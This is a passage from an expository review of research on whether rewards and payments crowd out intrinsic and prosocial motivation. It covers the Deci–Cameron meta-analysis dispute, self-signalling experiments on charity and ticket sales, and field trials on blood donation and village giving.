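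Frey could answer that Deci and Ryan had already supplied the explanation, and that λ is large when people feel controlled. This is a fair answer if a researcher can say beforehand which rewards people will find controlling, but it is circular if he infers from a drop in interest that a reward was controlling. Ryan, Mims and Koestner helped to avoid this problem by sorting rewards in advance, according to whether people get them just for turning up, for doing the task or for doing it well. In 1999 Deci, Koestner and Ryan divided rewards for doing the task into rewards for working on it and rewards for finishing it, and used these categories to compare results from many laboratories.

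### The dispute over the averages

By the 1990s psychologists had run about a hundred experiments, most of them small. A meta-analysis pools such experiments by expressing each result on a common scale. The usual scale, d, is the average score of the rewarded group minus that of the unrewarded group, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. At a d of −0.40, about two-thirds of the unrewarded people would score higher than the average rewarded person if scores are normally distributed.

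In *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (1994), Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not, overall, reduce intrinsic motivation. Praise increased it. The only rewards that reduced it were tangible ones that people expected and received simply for doing a task, and even then the loss was small and appeared only in how long people continued the task afterwards. Cameron and Pierce also examined five studies that had followed the same individuals before, during and after repeated rewards, and found no loss of interest.

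Eisenberger and Cameron (1996) argued in *Detrimental Effects of Reward: Reality or Myth?* that rewards do harm only under highly restricted conditions, which teachers and managers can easily avoid by rewarding good work instead of mere participation. Their explanation for the harm required neither autonomy nor self-inference. People who get the same prize however well they perform learn that their effort makes no difference, so they stop trying. If they are right, the usual experiment exaggerates the danger, because it gives a single reward for a few minutes' activity of any quality, and few employers or schools reward people this way for long.

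Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) replied with *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, which pooled 128 studies and analyzed each type of reward separately.

| Reward | Effect on free-choice behaviour (d) | Effect on reported interest (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible, for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Tangible, for finishing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Tangible, for doing it well | −0.28 | No significant change |
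| Tangible, unexpected | No significant change | No significant change |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the reviewers pooled the experiments. Praise raised interest about as much as payment for finishing a task lowered it, so equal numbers of experiments on each would average out at almost zero, even though both rewards had clear effects. Cameron and Pierce reported praise separately, but their main conclusion was about rewards in general. They also pooled dull tasks with interesting ones. Nobody is interested in a dull task to begin with, and a reward can make it more attractive, so including dull tasks can hide a loss of interest in the interesting ones.

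Other differences came from coding. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. They said Cameron and Pierce had put experiments in the wrong categories, chosen unsuitable comparison groups, dropped extreme results as outliers and left out unpublished dissertations. Researchers often drop outliers to guard against errors, but these may have come from the conditions where rewards do the most harm.

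Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce (2001) challenged the 1999 analysis in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, so Ryan and colleagues are too generous when they write that no significant challenge followed. Cameron's team now separated interesting tasks from dull ones and, like the 1999 analysis, found that expected, tangible rewards reduce later interest in attractive tasks when the rewards depend only loosely on performance. On dull tasks, rewards increased later interest.

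By then the two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that praise helps, that unexpected prizes are harmless and that paying people just to do something they enjoy makes them do less of it afterwards. They still disagreed about rewards for doing well. Cameron and her colleagues found that these leave interest unchanged or raise it, whereas Deci's group found a loss. The loss was greatest in the few experiments where people received less than the full reward and so learned that they had done badly. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of money should leave those experiments out, but they may be the most relevant ones for managers, because under most bonus schemes many people don't get the top bonus.

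In *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (2014), Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, with more than 212,000 people, to see how well intrinsic motivation predicts performance with and without incentives. Intrinsic motivation was a medium to strong predictor in both cases, but it predicted performance less well when incentives were tied directly to performance, which Cerasoli and colleagues described as a kind of crowding out. It was also a better predictor of quality than incentives were, while incentives better predicted quantity.

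These are mostly correlations, and a weaker correlation does not mean anyone lost interest. If a bonus makes bored employees work as hard as enthusiastic ones, enthusiasm will predict performance less well even though everyone is as enthusiastic as before.

### What small experiments can hide

Pooling cannot correct for experiments that never reached a journal. Suppose the true effect is a d of −0.40 and a researcher compares two groups of 12, as in Deci's first experiment. The groups must differ by a d of about 0.85 for the result to be statistically significant at the usual level, so any significant result will overstate the effect by a factor of at least two. The researcher has only about a 15 percent chance of getting a significant result and would need roughly 100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance.

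If journals preferred significant results, the published average would be too large. Deci, Koestner and Ryan reduced this bias by including dissertations, but some unpublished experiments would still be missing. A preference for significant results would not by itself make payment appear to reduce intrinsic motivation, praise appear to increase it and unexpected rewards appear to do no harm. However, cognitive evaluation theory predicted this pattern, and researchers who believed the theory may have been quicker to publish results that agreed with it. The contrast between types of reward is therefore better evidence than the size of any one average, but weaker evidence than a few large preregistered experiments would provide.

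### A break or a lost interest

The free-choice period is usually short and begins soon after the reward ends. Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky (2017), in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Postreward Task Engagement*, observed people's choices for longer. Their participants chose repeatedly between solving a maths problem and watching a short video. They earned money for the problems during the middle rounds, then continued choosing without pay.

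The participants chose the problems less often immediately after the payments ended, as Deci would have expected. But they soon returned to their starting rate or a higher one, so the temporary payment increased the total work they did over the whole experiment.

Goswami and Urminsky conclude that people wanted a break. Payment had led them to put off leisure, and they caught up on it once the payment ended. The dip was smaller when the problems were easier, since people had less to recover from. It was also smaller when the payment had been larger. This second result is particularly hard for self-inference models to explain, because a larger payment accounts more fully for why people did the work, so they should infer less interest of their own. A defender may object that few people have much interest in maths problems to lose.

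The wish for a break cannot explain every after-effect. Deci's students had at least a day to rest between the paid session and the last one. The preschool children who had expected certificates had a week or two, which is too long for them to still be tired of felt-tip pens after a six-minute drawing session.

Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce (2020) reviewed more than a hundred tests of crowding out in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?* and found that typical designs do not rule out other explanations. They then ran a field experiment with a task that people enjoyed. Pay improved performance while people received it, but people who had come to expect pay and then did not get it could do worse than people who had never been paid. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce attributed this to the unmet expectation because they found no evidence that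 interest had been crowded out.

Deci's procedure was likely to disappoint people. He told both the puzzle solvers and the headline writers that the money had run out, so they knew they were no longer being paid for the same activity. Like the boys who refused to jeer at the tailor for a penny, they may have liked the activity as much as ever and resented the cut. A surprise prize doesn't cause this resentment, because nobody has learned to expect another. Disappointment could therefore also explain the difference between expected and unexpected rewards in the preschool experiment, which had seemed to favour self-inference.

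### The brain after the reward

Kou Murayama, Madoka Matsumoto, Keise Izuma and Kenji Matsumoto (2010) looked in the brain for signs of the loss of interest. They invented a game in which players try to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. The 28 participants, in Japan, found it surprisingly enjoyable. Half of them knew they would earn money for each success. The other half played without expecting money and received a comparable sum afterwards. Everyone then played a second round, knowing that successes would earn nothing.

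The researchers scanned the players during both rounds and let them play or do something else in free periods outside the scanner. Players who had been paid chose the game less often in the free periods than the others did. In the first round, success activated the striatum and midbrain, which respond to rewards, in both groups, but more strongly in the paid players. In the second round, these areas responded less in the players who had been paid than in the others. Ryan and colleagues report that players with weaker responses also spent less of their free time on the game.

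The scans show that success in the game had lost some of its value for the players, so politeness or a careless choice of pastime is a less likely explanation. They do not show why it lost value. The striatum responds to how a result compares with what a person expected. Players who had earned money for each success and now earned nothing might show a weaker response because they missed the money, felt controlled or had decided they did not care for the game.

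In a larger study, Konstanze Albrecht, Johannes Abeler, Bernd Weber and Armin Falk (2014) did not find the drop. They scanned 64 people, paying some for good performance, praising others for it and giving the rest neither. Money again increased activity in the striatum and midbrain while people were earning it, but after the money stopped, activity did not fall below that of the unrewarded group. After praise ended, these areas responded more strongly to success than before. The procedures differed, so this was not an exact replication. One is needed because Murayama's groups had only 14 people each.

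### Why a large loss should not last

Both sides of the dispute accept that expected, tangible rewards for attractive tasks reduce how much people later do them, which fits self-inference. But the averages also support Nisbett and Wilson's complaint that experiments of this kind change what people do more than what they report about themselves. Self-reports fell less than half as much as behaviour in the 1999 figures and did not fall at all in Deci's first experiment. If people make the inference, few seem to be aware of it. Arie Kruglanski, Sarah Alon and Tirtzah Lewis (1972) found that only 2 of 36 rewarded children named the prize when asked a week later why they had played.

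How long the fall should last depends on how people weigh their latest act against earlier ones. Suppose a girl rates her interest in drawing on a scale from 0 to 1 and starts at 1. A session without a reward counts as evidence for 1, and a session with a reward, if she discounts her interest completely, counts as evidence for 0. After each session, her new rating gives weight w to that session and 1 − w to her previous rating.

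| Weight of the latest session | After one rewarded session | After one more session, unrewarded | Unrewarded sessions needed to recover half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | About 7 |

A single rewarded session can cause a large fall only if she gives recent events a lot of weight, and then one unrewarded session will undo half of it. If she gives more weight to her history, the loss lasts longer but is barely noticeable. Self-inference can therefore explain a large loss or a lasting one after a brief reward, but not easily both, as long as she keeps drawing. With a weight of 0.1 on each new session, ten rewarded sessions in a row would bring her down to 0.35, and it would take about seven unrewarded sessions to repair half of that loss. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about years of paid work or school prizes than about the six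 minutes of a typical experiment.

The smaller dip after larger payments is a stronger objection to self-inference than the quick recovery that Goswami and Urminsky observed. The recovery does not by itself refute self-inference, because participants had to choose between the problems and the videos every few moments and so kept getting fresh evidence about themselves. A girl who ignores the pens for weeks gets no such evidence. To tell whether people have lost interest, are taking a rest or have a grievance, researchers would have to follow those who stop altogether and then persuade some of them to try again without a reward.

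## Is the observer oneself or other people?

Bénabou and Tirole's equations are the same whether the observer is oneself or other people, so a volunteer who works fewer hours once the charity pays her could be worried about either her own opinion of herself or other people's. To separate the two, researchers vary who can see the deed. If payment still damages people's image when nobody else can see, the damage should be to their self-image.

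### What removing the audience can show

In the earlier example of charity volunteers, suppose that image accounts for 14 unpaid hours, 10 from the wish to impress other people and 4 from the wish to think well of oneself. A reward of 5 an hour adds 5 hours through pay, but it also halves how much an hour's work reveals about the volunteer, which halves both image motives.

| Whose opinion matters | Hours gained from pay | Hours lost through image | Change in hours |
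|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's and her own | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Only her own | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Nobody's | 5 | 0 | +5 |

Comparing public with private work shows how much payment weakens the wish to impress others. The damage to self-image is the difference between the last two rows. An experimenter can't create the last row by removing the audience, because the volunteer still sees what she does. To detect the missing 2 hours, which are partial crowding out, the experimenter needs a separate estimate of the effect of pay alone.

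The example also assumes that the two image motives add together. They may not, because an audience can change what people learn about themselves. Someone who gives while his employer is watching has an outside reason to give, so he may give himself less credit for it.

### Clicking for charity

In 2009 Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier reported an experiment that varied both payment and publicity. They asked 161 Princeton undergraduates to press two keys in turn for up to five minutes. Each pair of presses earned money for a charity, starting at 1 cent for each of the first 200 pairs and falling to a hundredth of a cent beyond 1,200. Some randomly chosen students also earned the same amount for themselves. The researchers also chose at random who had to tell the other participants afterwards which charity they had worked for, how much they had raised and how much they had earned.

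The charity was either the American Red Cross, which most Princeton students liked, or the National Rifle Association, which most of them disliked. The averages below are for students who believed others on campus approved of their charity.

| Pairs of key presses | Without pay | With pay |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 548 | 740 |
| In public | 822 | 702 |

Publicity raised unpaid effort by half, from 548 pairs to 822 per student, although the extra pairs earned the charity less than 70 cents. Pay raised effort by about a third in private but had no significant effect in public, and the difference between the two effects was significant at the 5 percent level. Fatigue doesn't explain why pay had no significant effect in public, because 26 other students averaged 1,290 pairs when the researchers paid them well to press as fast as they could.

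The results for unpopular charities fit the theory less neatly. Without pay, students made the same small effort in public and in private, though the theory predicts that they would avoid working for such a charity in public. Pay raised private effort from 204 pairs to 559 but again had no significant effect in public, where it should have helped by letting students say they had only done it for the money. The wish to look kind can't explain this, because working for an unpopular charity earned students little credit for kindness that pay could take away. A dislike of looking greedy might explain it, since a paid student can look greedy whatever the charity.

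Ariely and his colleagues then tried a similar design with 151 people on exercise bikes at a university gym, who raised a dollar for charity with each mile. Pay added 0.56 miles in private and nothing in public, and the difference just missed the usual level of significance. But the researchers paid riders only in the last weeks of the campaign, so the paid and unpaid riders may have differed in other ways.

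The clicking experiment is good evidence that payment weakens the desire to impress others, though its eight groups had only about 20 students each. It provides little evidence about self-image. Pay raised clicking in private from 548 to 740, so it clearly did not cause net crowding out there, but it could still have caused partial crowding out. An independent replication would also be worthwhile, because in 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a different paper, on honesty, that Ariely had co-written. The journal acted on evidence that data in that paper were fabricated, which Ariely denies having done.

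### Cheap tickets with a donation

An experiment with cinema tickets provides the missing estimate of what money does on its own. In *Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior*, Dubé, Luo and Fang (2015) worked with a mobile phone company that texted 30,300 customers in a large Chinese city, offering each a ticket, normally 100 yuan, to an X-Men film. The discount varied at random, as did the amount the company would give to poor elderly people for each ticket sold. Customers bought the ticket on their own phones, so nobody around them needed to know.

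| Discount (yuan) | No donation | Donation of 5 | Donation of 10 | Donation of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 35 | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 60 | 6.0% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The percentages are the shares of customers who bought. Without a donation, a larger discount always sold more tickets. With a donation of 10 or 15 yuan, sales fell when the discount rose from 35 yuan to 50, which is net crowding out. The evidence for this drop is moderate. The published significance levels match one-sided tests, and two-sided tests give p-values of about 0.02 for the 10-yuan donation and 0.05 for the 15-yuan donation.

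In the bottom row, where the discount was 60 yuan, 42 of 700 customers bought the ticket when it was offered without a donation, and 42 of 3,000 bought it when it came with a 15-yuan donation to the elderly. The donation cost customers nothing, but it reduced the share who bought by about three-quarters.

Dubé and colleagues explain this by self-signalling. A customer who pays most of the normal price for a ticket that helps the elderly can feel generous, while one who pays 40 yuan suspects himself of bargain-hunting. They assume that self-image matters only when there is a donation, because nobody expects to learn how kind he is by buying an ordinary ticket. They need this assumption because customers plainly had no objection to bargains as such.

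To measure the strength of self-image, they fitted a model in which customers' satisfaction depends on the film, the donation, the price and what the purchase implies about their own tastes. In the version that fits best, about 98.5 percent of customers are neither very keen on the film nor very sensitive to its price, and the other 1.5 percent love the film but are extremely sensitive to its price. When the ticket costs 70 yuan and carries a donation of 15, nearly all buyers belong to the large group. At 60 yuan the small group starts buying, so a purchase suggests that the buyer belongs to it, and most buyers from the large group stop. The model predicts that the share of customers who buy falls from 2.7 percent to 1.5 percent.

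The estimates imply that customers got little satisfaction from the donation itself and a good deal from thinking well of themselves. But the fall in sales depends on their not wanting to see themselves as driven by low prices. When Dubé and colleagues fitted a version of the model in which customers cared only about seeming to value the donation, it could not reproduce the fall. So the fear of seeming greedy explains the result in this experiment, as it does for the unpopular charities at Princeton.

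This assumes a lot about someone reading a text message, who must be unsure which type she is but have a good idea of which types would buy at each price. The estimated weight on self-image also comes from the fall in sales it is supposed to explain, so it is not independent evidence that self-image caused the fall. But rival models that allowed sales to fall without self-signalling fitted the data less well, according to Chicago Booth's *Pairing Donations and Discounts Can Backfire*, a summary of the version published in *Marketing Science*.

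The sales are evidence against another explanation, that customers took the promotions as a sign that something was wrong with the film. If they had, the largest promotions should have put them off most, but a discount of 75 yuan without a donation sold more tickets than any other offer. In an earlier experiment with 10,500 customers, which used smaller combinations of discount and donation, a larger discount never reduced sales.

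The researchers telephoned some customers two days after the offer went out, and between 23 and 35 people answered for each of twelve offers. Respondents rated how much buyers had wanted to feel good about themselves by donating, on an 11-point scale. When the donation was 15 yuan, the average rating fell from 9.85 at a discount of 35 to 5.41 at a discount of 60. The abstract of the 2017 journal version of *Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior* also relies on these ratings.

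The survey answers are weaker evidence than they look, because some respondents had not bought a ticket, and the survey asked them why other customers had. It also asked buyers whether they considered themselves caring, which is closer to the belief in question, but Dubé and colleagues report that answers to most of their questions hardly varied between offers. Another question, in its Chinese wording, asked whether the donation campaign was genuine. Everyone gave a high rating, which suggests that customers trusted the campaign. The English version asks instead whether the deal seemed "too good to be true", which makes the same ratings look like suspicion.

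### Paying when nobody is looking

If people pay only to impress others, they should pay less in private. Ayelet Gneezy, Uri Gneezy, Gerhard Riener and Leif Nelson (2012) found the opposite in a restaurant where diners chose what to pay. According to *Awards*, a review by Gallus, Campbell and Gneezy (2025) that shares an author with the experiment, diners who put their money in a sealed envelope paid more than those who handed it to the owner. Self-signalling explains this if diners who pay in front of the owner feel that they have to, and so can't take the payment as proof of their own decency.

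The envelope may also have affected payments in other ways. A diner can't ask for change from a sealed envelope, so he may round up. He may also take the envelope as a hint that the restaurant expects a gift, or suspect that somebody is running a study.

In field experiments reported in the same 2012 paper, fewer people bought a product when they could name their own price than when it had a low fixed price. Gneezy and his colleagues think people would rather go without than feel bad about paying less than seems appropriate. A rule of fairness could produce the same result, because someone who thinks it wrong to underpay a seller has a reason not to buy, even if he would learn nothing about his own character from underpaying.

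Giving back money already earned is harder to explain as fairness to a seller. In *Forgoing earned incentives to signal pure motives*, Kirgios, Chang and colleagues (2020) paid 763 people online $2 each to write a kind letter to a child who would spend the holidays in hospital, then invited them to give up some or all of the money. Before the invitation, the researchers asked one group to treat the joy and hope they had spread as their reward. They asked a second group to treat the letter-writing practice they had gained as their reward, and gave a third group neither message.

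| Reminder before the choice | Average amount given up | Share who gave up anything |
|---|---|---|
| Joy and hope for the child | 47 cents | 41% |
| Practice at writing letters | 36 cents | 29% |
| None | 31 cents | 27% |

The reminder about joy and hope increased the amount people gave up by half compared with no reminder. Pressure from the request can't explain all of this increase, because the sentence about practice made the same request and had little effect. Sympathy for the child doesn't explain it well either, since the money would not go to the child. Kirgios and colleagues call the behaviour "motivation laundering", meaning that people give up a payment to show afterwards that they did not act for it. The reminder also worked better on people who had spent longer on their letters, which is broadly in line with the self-image model, although the researchers had not planned this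 test in advance.

Their second experiment had 17,968 gym members, who had earned an average of $2.04 in a four-week exercise programme. An email asked them to claim the money or donate it back to the programme, and some versions invited them to treat their new healthy habits as their reward. The invitation raised the share of donors by about one percentage point, from a little over 90 percent. But the researchers counted everyone who did not reply as a donor, so the high share mostly reflects unanswered email, and members who never opened the message learned nothing about their motives from donating.

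Kirgios and colleagues preregistered both experiments and published their data, but the experiments test only part of the self-image view. Everyone had already done the good deed for pay, so the results can't show that payment had discouraged anyone. In every version of the letter experiment, most writers kept all the money. Those who gave some back may have enjoyed being generous at that moment, without revising their view of why they had written.

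### Medals, certificates and applause

Awards can also help separate the motives, because an organiser can change the prize money and the publicity independently. Gallus and colleagues divide an award's value into its tangible value, the signal it sends to others and the signal it sends to the winner. Cash attached to a medal for bravery has tangible value, but it might make both the public and the soldier wonder why he fought. A medal presented in private loses most of its signal to others but still sends one to the winner.

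Their review covers 37 studies, including several that compare public with private awards. Among 2,009 blood donors, people gave more often just before they qualified for a medal presented at a ceremony and announced in the local newspaper, but not before medals they collected quietly from an office. This suggests that donors wanted others to know, but the quiet medals marked 8 to 24 donations and the public ones 50 to 100, so the two kinds went to donors at different stages.

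Laboratory results are mixed. In one experiment, 279 students improved as much when they learned their rank privately as when the best received public applause. In another, with 156 students, sellers who got a symbolic ribbon in private provided better quality, but the benefit disappeared when the ribbons were public. In a third, with 378 students, a public ceremony closed the gap between men and women in sharing ideas, while private awards did not.

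A private award may work for reasons other than self-signalling in Bénabou and Tirole's sense. People choose their own good deeds, but someone else decides to give them an award, so the winner may be learning what the giver thinks of her, as in the informed-principal model. Gallus and colleagues count the giver's choice as part of the self-signal, which makes their category broader than the one in the self-image model. They also used their own judgement to assign each study to its likely mechanism. They propose that future experiments vary what the winner and the audience know about the giver, which would help separate the two kinds of inference.

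### Other observers and a better test

Privacy is seldom complete. The letter writers knew that researchers would record their choices, and Kirgios and colleagues accept that some may have wanted to impress them. The phone company knew who had bought tickets, and buyers took 1.7 tickets on average, so many had a companion who might hear about the offer. People may also behave well in private out of habit, because others are usually watching, or because they imagine telling a friend later what they did. All of these explanations could hold even if people were certain about their own character.

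Zachary Grossman (2015) looked for signalling to oneself and to others in laboratory decisions about sharing money with a stranger. He varied how likely a decision was to take effect and what other people could see about it. A generous decision that probably won't take effect costs little on average but can still make the giver feel generous, so people who care about their self-image should choose it more readily. Grossman found evidence that people wanted to look good to others, but little evidence that they were signalling to themselves. A defender of self-signalling can reply that people may give themselves little credit for generosity that will probably cost them nothing.

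Most of this evidence consists of choices, from which the researchers infer what people wanted to believe about themselves. Dubé and colleagues asked about motives after the purchase. Kirgios and colleagues asked the letter writers whether they had written mainly to help a child and whether their decision was authentic, but treated these questions as exploratory. The theory is about how payment changes people's opinions of themselves, but neither team recorded those opinions both before and after a payment.

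A better test would alter what people can learn about themselves while keeping the audience the same. Participants could work alone for a good cause under code numbers that the researchers can't connect to names. An open lottery would decide who gets paid, so the offer wouldn't reveal the payer's opinion. Beforehand, half the participants would receive a detailed record of their past generosity, so they would learn little about themselves from one more good deed. If people are signalling to themselves, payment should weaken non-financial motives more in participants without a record than in those with one. An imagined audience or a rule of fairness should affect both halves equally. The record might make some people complacent, but it should do so whether or not they are paid.

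Before and after the work, the researchers would also ask participants how generous they thought they were. If the record changed the effect of payment by a fifth of a standard deviation, the researchers would need nearly 800 people in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change.

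## Do payments backfire when the conduct helps others?

For almost forty years, nobody tested Titmuss's claim about blood with an experiment. Economists have since tried paying people to give blood, get vaccinated, collect for charity and work in public health. In large field trials, payment usually increased the conduct. Net crowding out appears mainly where the sums were tiny, the samples small or the choices hypothetical. Partial crowding out is harder to rule out, because few of these studies estimate how much the money would have increased the conduct if intrinsic motivation had stayed the same.

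### Blood

Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, recruited students in Gothenburg, Sweden, who had not given blood in the previous five years. They randomly assigned the students to three rooms and invited them all to take the health examination that Swedish donors must pass before their first donation. They offered no payment in the first room and 50 kronor (about $7) in the second. In the third, students could keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

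| Students who agreed | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor, to keep or give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (262) | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women (153) | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men (109) | About a third | About a third | About a third |

The fall from 43 to 33 percent among all students is not statistically significant. If each room held the same number of students, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 24 percentage points to a rise of 4. The fall among women is net crowding out and is significant at the 5 percent level, but there were only about 50 women in each room. Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare the sexes, and when they controlled for the women's faculty, the fall was significant only at the 10 percent level.

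The third room, where students could give the fee to charity, helps to separate the explanations. Students in both paid rooms were offered the same sum for the same examination, so they had equal reason to suspect that it was unpleasant. Mellström and Johannesson favour Bénabou and Tirole's image model because a woman who gives the fee away can show that she did not come for it. About three-quarters of the women who agreed to the examination in the third room gave the fee away. But an autonomy theorist could reply that the choice made the payment feel less controlling, and the charity also gave students a second good cause to support.

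The experiment cannot show whose opinion the women cared about. Students who refused left the room, while those who agreed stayed and went to the hospital together by bus, so everyone could see who had volunteered. None of the students who turned down the paid offer gave the payment as a reason when asked. That is weak evidence against the image model, since people seldom admit to worrying about how others see them.

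Much larger American studies found that rewards increase donations. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) combined records of nearly 14,000 Red Cross blood drives with a field experiment. More valuable rewards brought in more donors, and the share of donors who were ineligible to give did not rise, contrary to Titmuss's fear that paying for blood would lower its quality. However, many of the extra donors had skipped a nearby drive that offered no reward. If a drive gains 20 donors but 8 would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive, the total number of donors rises by only 12. A researcher who looked only at the nearby drive might mistake its loss of donors for crowding out.

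The same economists offered gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 in an experiment with nearly 100,000 people. In *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), they report that the cards increased donations, and that larger cards increased them more. Donations dipped briefly after the offer ended because some donors had come early to get a card, but there were no long-term effects. An evaluator who counted only the first weeks after the offer could have mistaken this change in timing for an after-effect of the reward.

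An earlier version of the paper, *Rewarding Altruism?* (2011), reported that people who received a surprise reward were less likely to donate afterwards than people who received nothing. The economists suggested that the surprise had damaged some donors' intrinsic motivation. If so, self-inference is an unlikely cause, because it predicts that surprise rewards do no harm, as was the case with the preschool children's unexpected certificates. The surprised donors may have resented the reward or waited for another one.

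Lacetera and Macis (2012), in *Time for Blood*, also found no fall in the membership of Italy's main blood donor association after a law gave donors paid leave. A 2013 review by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, quoted in Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?*, found that 18 of 19 kinds of reward raised donations, the exception being a free cholesterol test. But Claudia Niza, Burcu Tung and Theresa Marteau (2013) pooled a smaller set of studies and found that incentives had no significant effect on donations.

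Macis attributes the older, more negative findings to uncontrolled comparisons, surveys and hypothetical questions. That criticism does not apply to the Gothenburg experiment, in which students made an actual choice involving real money. Its small sample is a better reason to doubt the result. The two experiments also used different rewards, and a gift card looks more like a thank-you than cash does.

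The Red Cross results also do not rule out partial crowding out. A $5 card may have weakened people's other motives for donating and still increased turnout, but by less than it would have otherwise. To test this, researchers would need to know how the card affects people who do not care about patients at all, and few such people come to blood drives.

### Civic duties

The largest fall comes from a survey in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, for which Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997) interviewed 305 residents of a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. About 51 percent said they would accept the site. When the interviewers asked the same people to suppose that parliament would pay every resident between about $2,000 and $6,500 a year, acceptance dropped to 25 percent. The size of the payment made no significant difference.

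When the interviewers raised the offer to residents who had refused, almost nobody changed their mind, which suggests that they weren't refusing just to get a better offer. Few residents said that higher compensation implied greater danger. However, this was a survey with hypothetical offers, so residents gave up no real money by refusing.

Bem's self-inference cannot explain the fall, because residents had not yet accepted any waste or money and so had no paid conduct to learn from. Self-signalling can explain it, because a resident might foresee that taking the payment would feel like taking a bribe. The fall would also make sense if residents followed a rule that civic duties are not for sale, even if they had no concern for their self-image.

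In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini reported a similar fall in what people actually did. Pairs of Israeli high-school students went door to door collecting for charity. Some were offered no pay, while others could earn 1 or 10 percent of what they collected, paid from the researchers' own funds. In a second experiment, university students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test at different rates of pay.

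| Payment | Average result |
|---|---|
| Collecting: none | 239 shekels |
| Collecting: 1 percent | 154 shekels |
| Collecting: 10 percent | 219 shekels |
| Test: none | 28.4 correct answers |
| Test: 0.1 shekel per correct answer | 23.1 |
| Test: 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| Test: 3 shekels | 34.1 |

A tiny payment produced worse results than no payment in both experiments. The 1 percent commission on 239 shekels comes to about 65 American cents, shared by two people. The fear of seeming greedy that Bénabou and Tirole describe could explain such a sharp drop, but people may also have inferred from the small offer that the payer placed little value on an afternoon's work.

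A wish to look kind probably does not explain the whole pattern, because answering the test questions helped nobody. The students had received a flat fee for coming, and they may have thought of it as covering their effort until the researchers offered a separate, very low payment for each answer. The researchers did not observe what people did after the payments stopped in either experiment, so the results do not show whether anyone's interest had changed.

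### Gifts to the village

To test partial crowding out cleanly, researchers need people whom the reward doesn't directly affect. Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, did this in rural Senegal by capping the reward. Each of 2,058 villagers played two games with real money. In the plain game, the villager divided 1,200 CFA francs (about $2, or half a day's farm wage) between herself and a local school, clinic or mosque. In the bonus game, she started with 1,000 francs and received another 200 if she gave at least 200.

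Someone who gave 500 francs in the plain game can give 500 in the bonus game and still go home with 700. The bonus gives her no financial reason to change her gift. Lancker and colleagues assume that people enjoy the act of giving itself, a pleasure economists call warm glow. Let I(g, b) be the warm glow from a gift g when the bonus is b. Above the cap, a larger bonus changes the best gift by

dg/db = −I_gb / (v_GG + u_xx + I_gg)

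The denominator is negative because each additional franc adds less than the last to the satisfaction people get from the village's gain (v), from their own spending (u) and from giving. The numerator depends on I_gb, the bonus's effect on the warm glow from giving one more franc. If the bonus reduces that warm glow, I_gb is negative and people give less.

Among the 1,792 people who gave between 200 and 1,000 francs in the plain game, the average gift fell 13 percent in the bonus game, from 441 francs to 386. The average gift across the whole sample also fell, from 475 francs to 410, because the 116 people who gave more to earn the bonus were too few to offset the smaller gifts from others. Part of that overall fall occurred because nobody could give more than 1,000 francs in the bonus game.

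Lancker and colleagues conclude that the bonus crowded out warm glow, but problems with the order of the games weaken that conclusion. Interviewers were supposed to toss a coin to decide which game came first, yet 69 percent of people played the plain game first, probably because some interviewers skipped the toss. People gave 88 francs less in the bonus game than in the plain game when the bonus game came second, and 17 francs more when it came first. Lancker and colleagues infer that a payment reduces giving most among people who have already given without one. But the figures fit equally well if people gave about 53 francs less in whichever game came second and the bonus reduced gifts by another 36 francs, or about 8 percent.

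The villagers also had less money in hand when they chose how much to give in the bonus game. On average they gave 40 percent of the maximum in the plain game and 41 percent in the bonus game. Someone who always gives 40 percent of the money she has in hand would give less in the bonus game even if she enjoyed giving just as much. Lancker and colleagues reply that such a habit should reduce gifts whichever game comes first. But if people also give less in the second game, the habit may have reduced gifts in both orders.

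Self-inference predicts that people who have just played for a bonus will give less in a later game without one. Lancker and colleagues found no significant effect of the order of the games on its own in one of their supplementary models, which suggests that giving did not fall in this way. However, their diagnostic tests favoured a different model.

The effect of the bonus is also hard to explain with the self-image model. A villager who gives 500 francs when 200 would have earned the whole bonus has shown that she did not give the other 300 for money, so a careful observer should still think her generous. Self-image can explain the fall only if people discount their own generosity as soon as any reward is present, even for the part of the gift that the reward did not pay for.

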